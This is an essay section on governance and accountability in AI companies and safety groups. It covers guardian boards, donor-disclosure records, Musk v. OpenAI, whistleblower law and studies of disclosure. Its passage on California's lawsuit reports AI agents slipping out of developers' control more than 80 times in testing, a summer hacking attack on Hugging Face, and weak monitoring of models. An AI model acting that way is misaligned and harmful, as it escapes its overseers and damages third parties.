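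Defenders of such structures reply first that OpenAI's board lost because it was unprepared. If it had written out its reasons, found a willing successor and given its main investor a day's warning, it might have kept more of the staff. This is plausible, but with only one example nobody can say how much those steps would have helped.

Another reply is that the structure mattered more after the crisis than during it. Because a charity controlled OpenAI, two attorneys general had a say in its restructuring, which they would not have had at an ordinary company. Kolter's committee also delayed models when nobody was threatening to resign. Guardians may lose the major confrontations and still change many ordinary decisions, which are easier to influence because less money depends on each one.

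At other companies, the guardians have prevailed. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 77% of the votes in the Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk. In October 2025, after a disagreement over how quickly to renew the board, the chair and six other directors agreed to leave, and the foundation's own chair took over. The staff did not revolt, and investors had little reason to resist because the foundation wanted the company to compete harder. The case shows that foundation control can work, but it leaves open whether that control would survive if the foundation asked the company to give up profit.

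Staff could also side with the guardians. Many of Anthropic's employees joined for its mission, and if the trust objected to a dangerous launch, they might refuse to overrule the trust. This is the most hopeful reading of the rule that gives employees a say. Their support would depend on whom the company hires, and turnover could undo it within a few years. Boards could find out early where staff stand by asking them in an anonymous annual survey whether they would support a costly delay.

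Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, raise the opposite worry, that guardians whom investors did not elect may have too much power. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it gave an independent board authority over the brand's social mission. In 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. Unilever responded in 2022 by selling the Israeli business to a local company that would continue those sales. The independent board sued to stop the deal and failed. The dispute was costly for Unilever, but it also supports the Harvard chapter, since Unilever held the assets and got its way.

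Both criticisms can be true, because a guardian can be too unaccountable for investors' comfort in ordinary years and still too weak in a crisis. Founders who want the structure to survive a crisis have to reduce what others can take away. They can keep a cash reserve, spread computing contracts over several suppliers, and give staff a smaller part of their pay in shares whose value depends on the next launch. These measures slow the company's growth, so a founder's willingness to take them is evidence of commitment to the stated purpose.

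### Rules for a ten-person nonprofit

A small nonprofit has no share classes or investors, and its director can usually dominate a board of friends. These rules require few enough resources that a small nonprofit can adopt them.

1. *Purpose.* The bylaws state in one sentence what the organization is for and in another what it will not do. Changing either takes two-thirds of the directors and 60 days' public notice.
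2. *Board.* Of five directors, at most one is an employee and at most one has ties to the largest donor. Nobody serves more than six years.
3. *Information.* Once a year, a director who isn't an employee talks to each member of staff alone. At an hour each, this takes about ten hours.
4. *Conflicts.* Directors and senior staff list their investments, other jobs and close personal ties every year. Anyone with a stake in a decision leaves the room, and the minutes record it.
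5. *Donors.* The website names everyone who gives more than 1% of the budget, with the amount. No donor may approve findings or delay their publication.
6. *Reserve.* The organization saves until it could go a year without its largest donor. A group that depends on one donor for most of its income may never get there, and should aim for six months' costs.
7. *Dismissal plan.* The board keeps a written plan for replacing the director, with an interim successor who has agreed to serve and a lawyer who doesn't work for the director. The plan includes giving the director a hearing beforehand and the staff an explanation on the day.
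8. *Renewal vote.* Every five years, the organization closes unless two-thirds of the directors vote to continue. The bylaws name the charity that would receive the remaining money.

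## Using disclosure laws, courts and whistleblowers

A board that adopts a rule about naming donors can repeal it or quietly stop following it. An outsider who doubts an organization's account of itself therefore needs sources it doesn't control, such as legally required filings, court cases and employees who are free to talk.

### What public records show

No single public record lists everyone who funds an AI safety group. The table covers the records that someone checking a group is most likely to need.

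| Record | What it shows | How late it arrives | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form 990 | A nonprofit's mission, spending, leaders' pay and grants to others | Up to ten and a half months after the financial year ends | Donors' names, unless the filer is a private foundation |
| Federal election reports | A super PAC's spending, and donors who gave more than $200 in a year | Weeks or months; gifts from the last 20 days before a general election appear about a month after it | The people behind a nonprofit or company that gave |
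| Federal lobbying reports | Who lobbied for whom, on which bills, and roughly what it cost | 20 days after each quarter | Which officials the lobbyists met and which side they took |
| California ballot-committee reports | Donors to a ballot measure campaign, including some who gave through nonprofits | 24 hours for gifts of $1,000 or more in the last 90 days; longer before that | Spending to influence a bill instead of a ballot measure |
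| California top-funder rules | A committee's three largest donors of $50,000 or more, on the advertisement itself | At once | Smaller donors, and messages that don't concern a measure or candidate |
| EU Transparency Register | Lobbying costs in broad bands, and funders who provide over €10,000 and over 10% of a nonprofit's budget | Yearly, for the last completed financial year | Smaller funders, and lobbying of national governments |

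Form 990 gives the most detail about an organization but arrives late. A nonprofit whose financial year ends in December can wait until the following November to file, so the public may not learn of a grant it made in January 2026 until November 2027. By then, lawmakers may have already voted on a bill the grant was meant to influence.

Federal lobbying reports can help expose a front group. If an organization other than the official client pays more than $5,000 in a quarter toward the lobbying and helps plan or supervise it, the report must name that organization. If an AI company paid for and directed a coalition's lobbyists, the report should therefore name the company. The rule doesn't apply if the coalition only collects endorsements.

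California requires political donations to be traced further back than federal law does. A nonprofit that puts more than $50,000 into the state's campaigns in a year generally has to report the donors behind the money. But the disclosure rules for advertisements depend on what the ad promotes. That is probably why the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition's messages no longer named OpenAI once the coalition's backers stopped promoting a ballot measure.

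The EU register relies on what organizations report about themselves. Its main penalty is removal, after which a lobbyist loses access to many officials but pays no fine.

### How a super PAC's donors can stay unnamed

A super PAC has to name its donors, but one of those donors can be a 501(c)(4) nonprofit that doesn't have to name its own. The money can travel like this:

1. A donor gives $1 million to the nonprofit's general funds. The nonprofit reports the amount to the tax authority without the name.
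2. The nonprofit gives $500,000 to a super PAC.
3. The super PAC reports a $500,000 gift from the nonprofit.
4. A voter who looks up the super PAC's advertisement finds the nonprofit's name and nothing further.

Federal law forbids making political contributions in someone else's name, so a donor who told a nonprofit to pass the money on would take a legal risk. The risk is much smaller for a donor who knows roughly what the nonprofit does but gives no instructions.

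Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* reported that Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million to super PACs. Anthropic, the group's only publicly known donor, had barred it from using Anthropic's $20 million donation to influence federal elections, so the $5.5 million must have come from donors the group did not name. Six people had given directly to the super PACs, and their names were public. They included Jan Leike, who now leads alignment research at Anthropic, and Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher who gave $500,000. Cohen said the group's use of a nonprofit to keep other donors private "seems pretty standard".

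Anthropic's restriction also limits election spending less than it seems to. A 501(c)(4) may not make elections its main activity, and tax lawyers commonly take that to mean it must spend less than half its money on them. If Public First Action spends Anthropic's $20 million on policy work, it can spend nearly $20 million of other people's money on elections.

When Transformer compared the two networks, the industry's was more open about election money. Leading the Future named all its donors, and its money flowed from the super PAC to its nonprofit, Build American AI, rather than the reverse. Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave in a "personal capacity" while OpenAI said it was staying out of the midterm elections. But the election report would show only who gave the money, not whether it also served the company.

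### Who can enforce a charity's purpose

A charity has no owners who can sue when its leaders misuse its money, so US states give the job of suing mainly to their attorneys general. The San Francisco Foundation published a petition about OpenAI that sets out the rule in California. Courts there treat all of a charity's assets as held in trust for its purpose, and the attorney general has the power and the duty to make sure the charity uses them for that purpose.

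California also lets a charity's directors, officers and members sue, but they are often the people a critic would want to accuse, or their friends. Other people can sue with the attorney general's permission. Donors usually can't sue without it, because a gift stops being theirs once they make it. The main exception is a donor who attached clear conditions, as the Robertson family did at Princeton. Members of the public can't sue merely because they think a charity has strayed from its purpose.

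The attorney general therefore has great discretion, and nobody can easily force the office to act. Musk tried to bring the office into his lawsuit, but it did not cooperate. MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta objected partly because the US Constitution limits suits against states in federal court. Bonta's office was conducting its own investigation, which lasted about a year and a half and ended in the 2025 agreement with OpenAI.

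Regulators often need others to point out a problem. When the chip company Cerebras prepared to go public, its filing revealed that Altman, Brockman and another OpenAI director, Adam D'Angelo, owned part of the company. OpenAI had signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of how OpenAI has followed its agreement with California. ArcaMax reported that a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI wrote to Bonta that the holdings were "evidence of self-dealing".

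The holdings show a conflict of interest, but they don't show that the contract was bad for OpenAI. California law allows a charity to do business with a company in which a director has a stake if disinterested directors properly approve the deal and it is fair to the charity. The attorney general could settle the question by asking for the meeting minutes, which outsiders can't see.

The same review contains a point in OpenAI's favor. On September 9, 2026, about seven weeks before its deadline, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as the second director to serve only on the foundation's board.

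### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk's lawsuit was the most prominent attempt by a donor to enforce OpenAI's purpose. He accused OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of breach of charitable trust (using charitable money for something other than its purpose) and unjust enrichment (unfairly keeping a benefit). He also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach. He wanted the court to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure, and he wanted $150 billion to go to charity (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

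Musk had three years to sue and filed in 2024, so he had to persuade the jury that he had no good reason to discover the alleged breach before 2021. He said he realized what had happened only in late 2022, because of Microsoft's $10 billion deal. OpenAI and Microsoft answered that he had made his donations, and OpenAI had spent them, years before the 2021 cutoff.

On May 18, 2026, all nine jurors found that Musk had filed both claims too late. That was enough to defeat the claims, so the jury did not decide whether his donations had created a charitable trust or whether anyone had breached it. Nor did it decide on Microsoft's role or OpenAI's argument that Musk's own misconduct should bar him from a remedy. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims the same day.

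Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) reports that Musk called the result "a calendar technicality" and planned to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He would face poor odds there because appeals courts seldom overturn a factual finding, such as when someone should have known something, and the judge said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported this one.

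A deadline like this for filing suit works badly when an organization drifts from its mission gradually, though it works well for a single broken promise. OpenAI, for example, moved away from its original structure in steps between 2019 and 2025. A donor who sued after the first step might have had too little evidence, and one who waited for the last might be too late. California's attorney general has ten years to bring a case over a charitable trust.

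Musk might have struggled even if he had sued in time. His lawyers pointed to a 2015 message in which he told Altman that governance was "critical" and that he didn't want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. OpenAI's lawyers said his donations were not specific enough to create a trust. A donor who wants to be able to enforce a purpose should put it in a signed agreement, along with what happens to the money if the purpose changes.

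The trial revealed little about whether OpenAI's models are safe. The judge repeatedly stopped both sides from presenting evidence on AI safety, because the case was about a charity's money.

### California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company over the July attack on Hugging Face. The main accusation in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is that OpenAI "misled and endangered the public" by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The complaint cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices, and its public nuisance law. Both laws apply to companies that have never had a charitable purpose, so the case does not seem to rest on OpenAI's charitable commitments.

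The Unfair Competition Law lets the state base a claim on a breach of almost any other law, so the case could still include a charity claim. Bonta may have alleged deception because it is easier to prove. To show deception, the state has to prove that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead people, but not that OpenAI meant to mislead them. To show a breach of charitable purpose, it would have to argue about what "benefits all of humanity" requires.

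The choice of law matters to anyone comparing a company's promises with its conduct. If California wins, companies will have to be prepared to defend their public descriptions of monitoring and secure testing in court. They might respond by improving their safeguards or publishing vaguer descriptions.

During the investigation, OpenAI told the state it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times in testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The other 50 or so may have been minor, and OpenAI may still have been examining some of them. The state alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of them all. In its complaint, the state describes some of what OpenAI handed over as "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer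 hacking spree*, 2026).

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri answered that the state was singling out one company over a problem every major AI developer has identified. Pusateri also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet tested either side's account.

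The fines alone would not trouble OpenAI. The law allows $2,500 per violation, so if a court counted each of 80 incidents once, each defendant would owe $200,000. But a court could count far more violations, such as one for each person OpenAI misled. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits and change how it tests models. The change to testing would probably matter most.

Four nonprofits sued five AI developers under the same law a few days earlier. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business as defendants. Unlike the state, private groups must show that the practices they object to cost them money or property.

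### What insiders are free to say

Employees often know about a problem long before regulators do, so a company's rules about what they may say affect how much outsiders can learn. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned.

After the news site Vox published the terms, OpenAI apologized and removed them from its exit paperwork. It told former employees that it would not take back their vested shares, and it released them from the promise unless the company had made the same promise to them. Silence from people who left earlier is therefore weak evidence that they were content, since a researcher who left in 2022 and never complained may have kept quiet because of a signed agreement.

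The following month, current and former employees published an open letter asking AI companies to let staff raise safety concerns internally and publicly without fear of retaliation (The Star, *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks*, 2024). Senators also questioned OpenAI about its agreements. Stephen Kohn, a lawyer for OpenAI whistleblowers, said the senators' requests were "not sufficient" to remove the chilling effect, according to Whistleblower Network News.

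California has since passed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and includes some of the protections the employees wanted. A bill in Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further.

| | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act, as introduced in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | Employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees and contractors |
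| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of federal law involving AI, a security weakness, or a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger |
| Whom they may tell | The state attorney general, federal authorities, their managers, and colleagues who can investigate | Federal regulators, Congress and their managers |

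SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk narrowly, as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A safety researcher who noticed a smaller danger, or a sales engineer who noticed one of any size, might have to rely on other laws. SB 53 also requires the largest developers to give employees a way to report concerns anonymously and to update them on what happens next.

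Neither the law nor the bill lists journalists or outside safety groups among the people an employee may tell, a gap that became important in October 2026.

#### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

Twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar wrote to Altman on October 29 about three researchers OpenAI had dismissed, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI had reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at Redwood Research. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said it had dismissed them for breaking its rules on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. The researchers said they had never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company.

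Both statements could be true if OpenAI's rules covered more than confidential information. The missing messages might have settled the matter. The lawmakers called the three "apparent whistleblowers", but that label is accurate only if they were reporting a danger, which is one of the facts in dispute. Even if they were, SB 53 protects disclosures only to certain recipients, and Greenblatt would not have been one of them.

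Another claim in the letter is easier to check. The lawmakers cited a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. If documents support this, they would show that executives chose speed over safety when the two conflicted. The lawmakers added that OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings when it answered an earlier letter in August.

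Members of Congress asked for answers by November 13, but a letter from individual members has no legal force. Congressman Greg Casar's office had already complained that OpenAI and Anthropic left out information he had requested. A committee can issue a subpoena, which a company can't simply ignore, but that usually needs the majority party's support.

### The case against naming donors

Laws that force groups to name their supporters can also expose people to harm. In 1956, Alabama demanded that the NAACP, the civil rights organization, hand over a list of its members in the state. The NAACP showed that people known to be members had lost jobs and faced threats of violence. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the group could keep the names private, because exposure would discourage people from joining.

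The court extended that protection in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021). California had required charities that raised money there to confidentially give the attorney general the names of their largest donors. The state said it needed the lists to detect fraud, but it had hardly ever used them to start an investigation. It had also left nearly 2,000 of them publicly accessible on its website. The court struck down the requirement for all charities by six votes to three. California can still demand a list from a charity it is investigating.

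The foundation that won the case belongs to a conservative political network, but the American Civil Liberties Union and the NAACP's former legal arm supported its argument. AI safety groups and their opponents have similar reasons to worry about donor disclosure. An engineer at an AI company might want to support a group that criticizes her employer without her employer knowing. OpenAI's subpoenas to small nonprofits show that a powerful company may want to know who funds its critics.

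Supporters of disclosure reply that money spent on elections is different. *Citizens United* (2010) let companies spend unlimited sums on elections, but eight of the nine justices upheld rules that make spenders identify themselves. The court has also said that a group can win an exemption if it shows a reasonable probability that disclosure would bring threats or harassment. The dissenting justices in the 2021 case preferred such exemptions to freeing every charity from the rule.

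The comparison with NAACP v. Alabama is also weak when the donor is a large company. The NAACP's members needed protection from people with power over them, but a company that pays for a child safety coalition may be hiding its own power from parents and lawmakers.

A threshold would answer much of the objection. Groups that lobby or campaign could be required to name anyone who provided more than 10% of their budget, as the EU register requires of many nonprofits. A group with a budget of $5 million would have to name a donor who gave $600,000 but not an engineer who gave $1,000. This rule would have exposed OpenAI's role in the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition. It would need to count related donors together, since a sponsor could otherwise stay below the threshold by dividing its money among ten companies.

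### Whether disclosure changes anything

Disclosing a conflict of interest does not always protect the people who hear about it. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked volunteers to guess the value of coins in a jar they saw only briefly, with advice from other volunteers who could study it closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others earned more when it was too high. The researchers told only some of the guessers about the second arrangement.

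Advisers with no conflict of interest suggested about $16.50 on average, those with an undisclosed conflict about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24. Guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so their guesses were less accurate than those of guessers who hadn't been told.

Cain and colleagues offer two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate to offset the discount they expect, or they may feel free to mislead people who have been warned. The volunteers played for small sums and had no reputation to protect, so an evaluator that hopes to work for years may behave better. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a line about funding at the end of a report resolves the conflict of interest.

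Disclosure was more useful when advisers could refuse the conflict of interest. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) let advisers choose whether to accept an incentive that conflicted with the interests of the people they advised. More of them refused it when they would have to disclose it, because refusing let them tell people they had no conflict. An evaluator deciding whether to accept free use of a company's models, or a gift from one of its shareholders, faces a similar choice. A duty to publish such gifts may do more good by discouraging the evaluator from taking them than by informing the evaluator's readers.

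Names also seem to affect how voters react to political advertising. An experiment in *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors* (Ridout, Franz and Fowler, 2015) found that an attack from an unknown group was more persuasive than the same attack from a candidate. Telling people about the group's donors removed that advantage. This gives some support to the suspicion that committees choose names such as "Jobs and Democracy" because voters know nothing about them. However, people in the experiment saw the donors' names along with the advertisement, and most voters will never open a federal election report.

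The evidence that disclosure improves an organization's work is more mixed. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that restaurants in Los Angeles became cleaner after the county made them display hygiene grades, and that 20% fewer people went to hospital with food poisoning. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) reexamined the data and traced the apparent health benefit to a salmonella outbreak that had raised the earlier figures. Even a grade that customers can read before they sit down may do less than its supporters hoped. A tax return that arrives 22 months after a grant will probably do less still, unless a reporter, donor or regulator looks for it.
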